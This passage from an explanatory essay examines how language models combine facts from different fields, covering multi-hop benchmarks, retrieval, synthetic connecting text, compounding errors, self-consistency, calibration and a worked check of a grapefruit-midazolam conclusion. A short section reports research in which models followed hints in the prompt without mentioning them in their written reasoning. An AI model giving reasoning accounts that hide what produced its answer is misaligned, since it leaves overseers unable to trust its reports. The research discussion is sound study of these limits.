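Models also have trouble drawing conclusions when all the evidence concerns one medical question. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions?* (2026), Jung, Diniz and colleagues built a test from about 9,110 questions that experts had answered in systematic reviews. They blocked access to the published answers, split each conclusion into separate facts and scored both correctness and completeness. The best agent in the original study scored 0.337 out of 1, according to the test's website, SciConBench. The score also falls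 when an answer leaves things out, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the claims were false.

### A disproof with borrowed tools

The best evidence that a model can join distant fields comes from mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning the number of pairs can't keep growing as fast as n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

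In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They describe what the proof uses from algebraic number theory, a field that most people working on the problem had little reason to use.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with a sequence of increasingly large number systems, with size measured by a quantity called degree. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences while limiting another measure of complexity. The systems in the proof contain many numbers of size exactly 1, and shifting a point by one of these numbers gives a second point one unit away. In the simplified version, the exponent is only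 about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people may have dismissed this route. With any single number system, adding more and more points gives a result no better than Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The improvement appears only when the degree of the system keeps growing. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from the true statement "no single system helps" that number systems are useless here. This is a mathematical case of a finding that holds only at one scale.

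In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to do to disprove the conjecture: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing results would complete the disproof. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but nobody had a reason to bring such a group together.

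The result is impressive because, unlike in the earlier test questions, nobody told the model which field to use. It is less clear how distant the fields were, since number theorists had already applied similar sequences to error-correcting codes and sphere packing. Wood also criticises the model's paper for not properly citing closely related ideas. This makes it harder to judge how much of the connection the model made itself.

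Mathematics is also unusually well suited to combining statements from different fields, because a theorem states the conditions under which it holds, and an expert can check that they are met before using it. The claim that fish oil lowers blood viscosity also holds only under certain conditions, but nobody has a complete list of them.

### Why haven't models made more connections?

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that have memorised so much human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that year that models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but he was less sure when he revisited the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's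 Question* (2025).

Slashdot reported a related complaint from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. He said that models only fill in the blanks between existing facts, when real breakthroughs require questioning what they have learned. He may be right about some breakthroughs, but Swanson's fish oil work filled in just such a blank, and a model that did this reliably would be very useful.

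*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, answers Patel by pointing to how people use models. A researcher's mind keeps working on old problems in the background, but a model responds to one request, then stops, and doesn't learn from its earlier thoughts. The essay proposes a program that repeatedly picks two concepts at random, asks a model for a connection between them, and has another model judge the idea. Gwern accepts that almost all combinations will be useless and guesses that the search could make a model's work up to 20 times as expensive.

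Judging the ideas could be a bigger obstacle than the expense. If 50 of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 concepts lead to a real discovery, and the judge approves 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones, it will approve 45 good ideas and about 500,000 bad ones. These numbers are invented, but even a fairly accurate judge will mostly approve bad ideas if good ones are rare enough.

Another problem with Patel's example is that two things that cause the same symptom don't necessarily respond to the same cure. Malaria and influenza both cause fever, but a malaria drug won't cure influenza. Many of the connections that a well-read person or model could notice fail in this way, so a model that makes few discoveries may still have noticed many connections that aren't true.

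The strongest version of the complaint, that models had never made such a connection, no longer holds after the unit distance result. But one result is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed. Wood warns that a published success leaves out every time a model wrongly claimed to have a proof. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that the best independent work by AI in mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some.

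That approach suits mathematics because experts can often check a short proof without doing an experiment. The simplified unit distance argument, for example, fits in a few pages. Testing a proposed link between a drug and a disease may take years of laboratory work and a clinical trial, so medical researchers can test far fewer wrong answers.

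## What makes models better at joining distant facts?

The simplest remedy is to put both facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall either. Developers usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt. This can supply facts the model never learned, including facts newer than its training data. But the program has to find the right passages, and the model still has to join the facts in them.

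### Finding a passage when the question doesn't name the bridge

Many search programs turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well when the question names the subject of the passage, but a two-hop question often doesn't.

A search for who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year Naples hosted the G7 summit will easily find a passage on the summit. It will also find many passages on the chemistry prize, but nothing in the question favours George Olah over any other laureate, because a page about Olah is unlikely to mention Naples. The question lacks the year, 1994, which would single out the right page.

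Iterative search gets around this by finding the passages one at a time. The model looks up the Naples summit, reads that it took place in 1994, and then searches for the chemistry laureate of 1994. The method is written chaining with a search at each step. As in any chain, errors accumulate over the rounds, and early ones can be hard to spot. For example, a model that misreads the year will find accurate documents about the wrong laureates.

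A program can also connect passages before anyone asks a question, by building a graph that links passages mentioning the same entity. *Question-Adaptive Graph Learning for Multi-hop Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a search program on questions generated from pairs of documents linked this way. However, the template for these questions names the shared entity, which makes them easier to match to documents than questions that leave it out.

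A graph also depends on recognising when two passages mention the same thing. The system in *SelfGraphRAG* (2026) can turn an entity that appears in separate passages into several unconnected points. This is probably a bigger risk when the passages come from distant fields, since a chemist may write "acetylsalicylic acid" where a doctor writes "aspirin".

Search can also fail when facts are very similar. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested search on pairs of facts such as how strongly the cancer drug erlotinib inhibits each of two proteins. Searching by similarity ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time, while looking facts up by their exact subject and relation solved the problem.

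Zahn and Chana also report that accuracy on multi-hop questions was 78.9% with their store of separately addressed facts and 31.6% with the facts in the prompt. They were testing their own system, and the test may have been very small, since the percentages match 15 and 6 correct answers out of 19.

### Errors that remain with the right documents

Researchers can separate failures of search from failures of reasoning by giving the model exactly the passages it needs. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) did this for chemistry in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They built 1,188 questions of one to four hops from recent research papers, taking each hop from a different source text.

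One question leads from carbon dioxide to formic acid and then to carbonylation, a way of making carboxylic acids. According to one passage, chemists can make formic acid from carbon dioxide. According to another, formic acid can replace toxic carbon monoxide in carbonylation. The question describes formic acid but doesn't name it.

Providing the passages raised average accuracy from 34% to 66%. The table shows the study's results by number of hops, averaged over 14 models.

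| Hops | Without passages | With the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 74% |
| 2 | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 33% | 64% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% |

The models still made errors when given the right documents, but not all of these errors came from joining facts. They got 26% of one-hop questions wrong even though the documents contained the answer. The error rate rose by another 10 percentage points from one hop to two, and by only about 4 more from two hops to four.

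If each hop had failed independently 26% of the time, accuracy would have fallen to 55% with two hops and 30% with four. Actual accuracy stayed much higher, so many of the one-hop errors probably don't compound with each added hop. Some may come from faulty questions. Experts rated 12 of 120 sampled multi-hop questions as poor, usually because they had several valid answers, and the grading compared each response only with the expected answer.

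Khodadad and colleagues also examined wrong answers to 50 of the harder questions. In 61% of cases, the model had used the passages but picked the wrong item from them. In the other 39%, its answer didn't appear in the passages, so it had apparently relied on memory. Supplying a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

The passages helped models trained to write out their reasoning more than they helped other models, widening their lead in accuracy from about 3 points to 7. This fits the knowledge floor that Gu and colleagues described, since writing out steps can't supply a missing fact. The models in the chemistry study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The questions also cover only chemistry, so the study doesn't show whether models would join supplied facts less well if the passages came from distant fields.

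### Writing new text that connects the facts

Retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged. If the difficulty comes from training text that seldom mentions two things together, developers can write text that does. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, introduced a method for this called EntiGraph. (They are a different team from the one behind SOCRATES.) It works in three steps:

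1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For every pair and every group of three entities, the language model reads the document again and writes about how they are related in it.
3. The researchers collect these texts and use them to continue training another model.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so a small collection can be used to produce a lot of text. The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens about them, or 350 for every original token.

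They then trained Llama 3 8B on this text and gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered accuracy, and training on paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph. GPT-4, the much larger model that generated the training text, scored 51.3% on the same questions without the documents, so Llama had learned facts that GPT-4 couldn't recall.

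This is good evidence that connecting entities helps a model learn what a document says. It's weaker evidence about joining facts, because each question concerned a single article and many may have needed only one fact. The model may have improved just because it saw the same facts many times in different contexts.

### Pairs that nobody thought to connect

EntiGraph tries every pair of entities in a document, so it doesn't depend on a person noticing that two might be related. But it doesn't generate text about pairs that span two documents. If each of the 265 documents contained 50 entities and no entity appeared in more than one, the pairs within documents would make up less than 0.4% of all possible pairs. The rest would include almost every combination of distant topics.

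Yang, Band and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of what such a method can achieve. In it, a learner memorises every relation it reads and infers no others. The generator repeatedly picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations from one to the other. If it finds one, it writes down how the starting entity relates to each later entity on the chain; otherwise it writes nothing.

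However long this continues, the learner can know only the pairs that some chain connects. For a very large collection with randomly placed relations, the share of such pairs approaches

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

Here λ is the average number of entities to which each entity has a stated relation, and ρ is the probability that following relations from an entity soon leads to a dead end. The square appears because the search must not reach a dead end either forward from the first entity or backward from the second.

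| Average stated relations per entity (λ) | Share of pairs that a chain connects |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 88% |

Real relations cluster by topic, so these figures are probably too optimistic for distant fields. The formula also counts every chain as valid, although a chain of tendencies can lead to a false conclusion. If the generator writes such a conclusion, a model trained on it could later repeat it as fact, without the steps that would let a reader question it. EntiGraph reduces this danger by keeping the source document in the generator's prompt, but this can't show whether a conclusion the document doesn't state is true.

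Later methods do connect documents. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) links any two entities that share a paragraph. It starts from one entity, moves to its neighbours and gathers paragraphs along the way, often from several documents. A language model then writes a connected account of them, with questions and worked answers. The researchers report that this method did better than the previous best on multi-hop questions about documents and about as well on reading comprehension.

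At each step, their program keeps the paragraphs most similar to its starting paragraph. This makes the text more coherent, but it will tend to leave out distant fields. For entities it has rarely used, the program instead makes random pairs and prompts the language model to compare them without forcing a connection. These pairs come closest to covering combinations that nobody thought of, although a comparison may teach the model only that the two things differ.

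*WRAP++* (2026) works on a larger scale. It uses connections between web pages to find pairs of related documents, then generates questions that require both documents to answer, expanding 8.4 billion tokens of source text into 80 billion. The researchers report that models recalled the facts more reliably after training on the expanded text. But connections between pages mostly reflect relationships that somebody has already noticed, so the method is poorly suited to finding new ones.

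### Adding more chained facts

The connecting text could also teach a model to chain facts that the text itself doesn't connect. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) tested this with questions based on Wikipedia. Earlier experiments had suggested that small models learn to chain facts internally only if their training data contains at least about 3.6 chained facts for each single fact. In the original questions, the ratio was about 0.5.

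Existing facts may not be enough to raise the ratio of chains to facts. In a two-hop chain, a fact that links Russ to Hay can be followed by any fact about Hay, so the ratio can't be much higher than the average number of facts per entity. If a typical entity has three recorded facts, the ratio can't go much above 3. Raising it for obscure subjects requires adding new facts as well as chains.

Abramov and colleagues used a language model to write both single facts and chained ones. For one kind of question, they increased the single facts from 200 to 800 and the chained facts from 100 to 5,000, which gave 6.25 chained facts for each single fact. They then trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

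| Kind of question | Facts used | Accuracy after adding facts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Seen in training combinations | 100% |
| Comparison | Not seen in training combinations | 96% |
| Composition | Seen in training combinations | 93% |
| Composition | Not seen in training combinations | 7% |

The paper's headline figure of 95–100% is for comparison questions, such as whether two landmarks are in the same country. These don't need a bridge, because the model can look up each country separately and then compare them. Composition questions, such as where somebody's spouse was born, do need one. On new facts, accuracy for composition questions was 7% with the added data and 3% without it.

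So the added text taught a general skill for comparing facts, but not for chaining them. The same pattern appeared in Zhang and colleagues' artificial world, where the model trained on about 6.8 chains per fact and still failed when neither fact in a question had appeared in its training chains. Raising the ratio of chains to facts apparently doesn't remove an ordinary network's need to see facts used in chains during training.

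Abramov and colleagues also found that false facts could help, presumably because the model was learning a pattern that doesn't depend on the content. That may be harmless in a test, but they acknowledge that invented facts could overwrite true ones, and they left measuring the damage to later work. Until someone measures the damage, a developer who wants reliable answers about medicine or law has good reason to avoid this method.

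### Practice in invented worlds

Invented facts are less risky if the model reads them in its prompt instead of memorising them. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about fictional people. In their main example, PhantomWiki, a program invents 25 people, writes an encyclopedia-style article about each, and generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the birdwatcher's friend?" The model gets all 25 articles in its prompt and writes out its reasoning, but a rule-based program checks only the final answer.

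After training on 10,000 such questions, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its scores on five other sets of multi-hop questions by 56% to 131%. Those questions came mostly from Wikipedia, and each prompt included the relevant paragraphs along with some distracting ones. The percentages are large partly because the model's initial scores were low, but other models with up to 4 billion parameters also improved.

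Training on questions about invented people probably helps with questions about real Japanese towns because the model learns a procedure. It had no memories of an invented birdwatcher to draw on, so it earned rewards only when it found the right articles and used them in the right order. With a real question, a model can earn a reward by recalling an association that gives the right answer, without chaining any facts. The program could also generate unlimited questions with reliable answers, from one hop to nine, so a weak model could succeed on the easy ones and then build on that.

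Three results support this explanation. The models improved on questions about new invented worlds, so they hadn't just memorised the training worlds. They also improved on questions with more hops than any in training. When they answered real-world questions, their written reasoning contained the correct intermediate answers more often, although training had never rewarded those steps.

Part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the right format. A model can score badly because its format is wrong, so Kabra and colleagues also trained models with a reward for the right format alone. The table compares the models' scores on HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions from Wikipedia. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the expected answer, and 1 is a perfect match.

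| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Reward for format only | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Imitating solutions to invented maths problems | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same maths problems | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Reinforcement learning gave the smaller model a clear benefit beyond the format. For the larger model, rewarding the format alone produced most of the gain, and the remaining difference of about 0.03 is close to the margin of error. The researchers' claim that the Qwen3 models improved entirely by learning to combine knowledge is therefore too strong.

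Practising the maths problems helped the models answer questions about Wikipedia, even though the problems contain no articles or family relations. That is encouraging if the aim is a general ability, but it makes it harder to tell which ability improved. The models may have become better at joining facts, or at working through long prompts thoroughly. Imitating written solutions didn't bring the same benefit, as Yuan and colleagues also found with string functions.

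Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better than training on invented ones. Because the prompts contained all the evidence, the study also can't show whether the models became better at joining facts they had to recall.

### Particular connections or a general ability

The remedies differ most in how well they work on pairs of facts that were absent from training. EntiGraph and its successors teach the model about particular pairs, and nobody has shown that this helps it with others. In *Grokking in the Wild*, the benefit for chained questions almost disappeared when the facts were new. Kabra and colleagues tested their models entirely on new facts and still found a benefit, so theirs is the best evidence here of a general ability. Looped architectures also let small models chain, from memory, facts that no training chain had used, but mainly in artificial worlds.

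Teaching particular connections also takes much more training as a collection grows. If the number of documents doubles, the number of entity pairs within documents roughly doubles, but the number of pairs across the whole collection roughly quadruples. A model with a general ability to chain facts doesn't have to be taught each connection, but it does need access to the facts, which retrieval can provide.

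Developers can also combine retrieval with training on connecting text. Yang, Band and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 56.2% on their questions with EntiGraph training alone, 60.4% with retrieval alone and 62.6% with both. Training on 455 million tokens of generated text therefore added only about 2 points to the retrieval score. However, each question named its article, so the search program found the right one more than 99% of the time. Learned connections might add more when the question doesn't name the relevant document.

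For distant fields, iterative search helps only if the model identifies the second field as relevant, as with the tenant's lease and the solvent in the soil. Khodadad and colleagues supplied the relevant passages with the question, as did Kabra and colleagues, so neither study measured whether a model would search for them.

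## How can a particular conclusion be checked?

Someone who has to rely on a single answer can start by identifying the step most likely to be wrong. If the steps fail independently and the model repairs none of its mistakes, the chance that the whole chain is right is the product of each step's chance of being right. Ten steps, each right 95% of the time, give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Three steps with accuracies of 98%, 80% and 98% give about 77%.

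Almost all the risk of error in the shorter chain comes from its middle step. Making the other two steps perfect would raise the chain's reliability only to 80%, while raising the middle step to 98% would bring it to 94%. Conclusions that cross fields often have one weak step like this, because a model usually knows one field less well than the other. If a reader has time to check only one fact, the best one to check is the one from the less documented field.

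### Do errors really multiply?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to s after H steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% per step, a chain is more likely to fail than to succeed from 69 steps on. At 99.9%, the figure is 693.

They then tested models on a task that needs no remembered facts and no planning. The prompt assigned numbers to words, and the model kept a running total as the researchers named one word per turn. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first total right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, which breaks the assumption of a constant p. Later answers got worse when the researchers planted more wrong totals in the earlier turns, so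 the models' own errors were part of the cause. Earlier errors didn't have this effect on Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one answer and be right at least 80% of the time, which under the multiplication rule means about one error in 10,000 steps.

Models can also do better on real chains than the rule predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on sequences of up to 20 tasks that involve calling web services. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single tasks, so the rule predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-task sequences, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't recheck every earlier step. The rest is probably because a model that completes the early tasks in a sequence tends to complete the later ones too.

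For example, suppose a model knows half of all topics perfectly and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, but it completes about 67% of ten-step chains, compared with 60% if it were 95% accurate on every topic, because more of its errors fall in chains that already contain one.

Some results fall below the rule's prediction. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the rule predicts 33% (0.758⁴), but the model completed 22%, though the longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

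Compounding a model's accuracy per step can predict its score well on one task and poorly on another. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy per step at 98.7% when it tracked the values of seven variables. That predicts 52% after 50 steps, and the model scored 55%. When it tracked objects on a grid, the estimate was 92.9% per step. That predicts 48% after ten steps, but the model scored 25%, and it predicts 2.5% after 50 steps, but the model scored 10%. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce this pattern, because the model would fail the hard ones early and the problems it still had right would be mostly easy.

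The same difficulty affects Toby Ord's proposal in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task. He has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether the rate is constant, and that researchers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out.

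Length alone adds little risk to a chain of two to four facts. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of 16 open models stayed at or near perfect accuracy on chains of up to 64 simple "if A, then B" steps. For a short chain, the product of the step accuracies is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the conclusion is correct, as long as the accuracy for the weakest fact isn't overestimated.

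### Which mistakes do models repair?

If a model gets 5% of its steps wrong but corrects half of those errors, it will complete 78% of ten-step chains correctly instead of 60%. Self-correction therefore matters, but the evidence on how often models do it is mixed.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the written reasoning of nine open models with disturbances such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, then let each model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, although early disturbances did more harm than late ones. But the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models had the knowledge to detect that the invented fact was false.

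A model's own factual error is harder to catch because it may not contradict anything else the model has learned. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examined first steps that a model got wrong on its own. Final accuracy was 40% lower on average after a wrong first step than after a right one. Problem difficulty explains some of this gap, but accuracy was also 33% lower among the easier problems.

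Models also correct other people's errors more readily than their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures this "blind spot" as how often a model fails to fix an error in its own output that it can fix in somebody else's. The rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced that average by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). These results suggest a quick check, which is to paste the chain into a new conversation as somebody else's work and ask what is wrong with it. This will catch slips, but it can't supply missing knowledge. The small models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

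A model's final success doesn't prove that it repaired an earlier error. *SecondChance* (2026) gives agents a task in which something has already gone wrong. In one software environment, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place.

In a chain of facts, a wrong intermediate answer is especially easy to miss because the later steps all fit with it. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a four-hop question whose correct chain runs from California to Samuel Brannan, then to Sacramento and Rio Linda. The system accepted another man, Francis J. Banfield, at the second hop. It then found evidence about New York City, which was coherent but belonged to a different question, and answered New Jersey.

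### Asking the same question again

A common way to check an answer, called self-consistency, is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. It works when the mistakes are random. If a model is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right 94% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less reliable than a single answer when the model usually repeats the same error. If each of the five samples has an 80% chance of using the same false bridge, the majority will be wrong 94% of the time. The effect depends on whether the wrong answers agree. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the most common of five answers is right about 66% of the time if the wrong answers are all different, but only about 32% of the time if they are all the same.

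Written reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per question from two sizes of Qwen3, with the reasoning mode on and off. On hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. Wrong answers agreed more with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of questions on which they were mostly wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average. So a reasoning model's answers deserve more trust overall, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if its wrong answers varied more.

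*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. A detector based on disagreement between samples did about as well as random guessing at telling these errors from correct answers, though it worked well on errors that varied. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly.

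Rewording a question to see whether the answer changes doesn't reliably catch errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) cites tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across different wordings.

Disagreement between answers is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one answer rests on a shaky step, unless the question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that models can look unsure just because they alternate between correct answers. For example, a model that knows the subject well will give different answers to "Which drug lowers blood pressure?" because many drugs do.

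### Asking a different model

A second model helps check a conclusion only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

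The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong, and they used multiple-choice questions, which offer few different wrong answers. Tan and colleagues included cases where the larger model was right. A second model is therefore quite likely to expose an error if it knows the subject better, but agreement between two models trained on similar text is weaker evidence that a conclusion is correct than it seems.

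Adding more models doesn't fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but the vote couldn't identify it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

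Here γ is the correlation between votes. Even if γ is only 0.1, a thousand votes give about as much information as ten independent ones. It would be unwise to assume that γ is low for a seldom-made connection, because every developer's training text has the same gap.

### Does confidence fall when the combination is new?

A reader can also ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relation between stated confidence and accuracy, but confidence changed too little between easy and hard questions. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' ability to judge their own answers doesn't carry over reliably from one kind of task to another. What internal signals indicate can even reverse. For one Qwen3 model in Althoubi's tests, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness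 with reasoning off and a sign of error with reasoning on.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) provides the closest evidence on chained facts. It tested models that search for documents in rounds and decide when to stop. On science questions with more hops, several models stopped too early more often, GPT-5 most of all, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed steady. Some of this rise comes from the measure itself, because a model can hardly stop too early on a one-hop question. The measure also tracks when a model stops searching, which may differ from the confidence it would state.

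No published test seems to isolate questions that require a new combination of facts the model already knows. Researchers could run one by asking a model the four questions about Naples and darmstadtium and requesting a confidence figure with each answer. If accuracy fell on the cross-field questions but confidence didn't, users couldn't tell from the model's confidence that those answers were less reliable.

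For now, a model's stated confidence is more useful for exposing inconsistency than for estimating the chance of error. Suppose a model gives 90% for each of two facts. The chance that both are true is between 80% and 90%, depending on whether the errors tend to occur together. If the model gives 97% for the conclusion, it must have some other basis for it, such as having read it somewhere, and the reader can ask what that basis is. Combining the figures by formula requires care. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) reports that one such method gave overconfident totals when it treated related signals as separate evidence.

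### Do the written steps show where the answer came from?

A written chain of reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness differs from correctness, because a model can write out the mistaken argument it used, or reach an answer by association and then write correct steps that it did not use.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research in which models often followed a hint at the answer in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5% of correct final answers followed at least one incorrect step, so a correct answer doesn't establish that the reasoning before it is correct.

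*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual reasoning steps were necessary to the answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical exam questions. The low figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they look, because the main comparison used film reviews and school maths, where a model may easily redo a missing step and reach the same answer.

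A reader can treat a written chain of facts as a list of claims and check each one independently, so its faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning matters less than it may seem. Once the reader has confirmed both dates in the Naples question, the conclusion holds even if the model guessed Olah first and filled in the year afterwards.

This works only if the list is complete. A model may have relied on an assumption it never wrote down, or on a suggestion in the user's question, and checking the visible steps won't reveal either. The risk is greatest when connecting two findings takes judgement, because the reasons for connecting them are the part most likely to be missing. Faithfulness also matters for predicting the next answer, because a correct guess this time gives little reason to expect a correct chain next time.

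### Checking one conclusion

Suppose a model concludes that a patient who drinks a glass of grapefruit juice before an operation will stay sedated for longer after an injection of midazolam, a common sedative. It bases this on two facts, one from research on food and the other from anaesthesia. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme called CYP3A4, and the body uses that enzyme to break down midazolam.

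The first check is to find each fact at its source. Both facts are true here, so the conclusion passes this check. The reader has to find the sentence that states the fact, since a document on the right subject may not contain it. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), a search system found the correct passage but not the needed fact in 27.3% of hops. This check catches invented and misremembered facts, including a false bridge like Francis J. Banfield. But an answer can be right even if the reader finds no support for it. *StepGap* (2026) ran an automatic checker on 82 multi-hop answers, and the checker flagged missing evidence in 56 of the 69 wrong answers and 12 of the 13 right ones.

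The second check is whether the bridge means the same thing in both sources. Here it doesn't quite, because the sources use one name for an enzyme that acts in two places. The juice blocks CYP3A4 mainly in the gut wall, while the liver clears most of the injected midazolam. Reading the original statements side by side catches such differences, along with changes of dose, species or patient group, but it will miss a difference that neither source mentions.

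The third check is to ask what else must be true for the facts to support the conclusion. A swallowed dose of midazolam passes through the gut wall, where the enzyme destroys part of it, so blocking the enzyme there lets more of the drug into the blood. An injected dose skips the gut, so the chain supports a conclusion about midazolam syrup but not about the injection. The reader should also ask whether the juice could affect sedation by another route, as in the example of the sedative that lengthened sleep but still left people groggy. This check depends on the reader's knowledge of both fields, and it can't rule out a route that nobody has thought of.

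The last check is to look for direct evidence on the conclusion. For example, when volunteers drank grapefruit juice, it raised the level of midazolam in their blood if they swallowed the drug but not if they received it by injection. A measurement like this can reveal a flaw that every earlier check missed, because it doesn't depend on the chain. An article that only infers the effect from the same two facts isn't direct evidence, because it repeats the argument without measuring anything.

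Such evidence often doesn't exist for topics that writers seldom connect, so failing to find any is only weak evidence against the conclusion. The Naples question is much easier to check because its relations are exact, and a reader only has to look up two dates.
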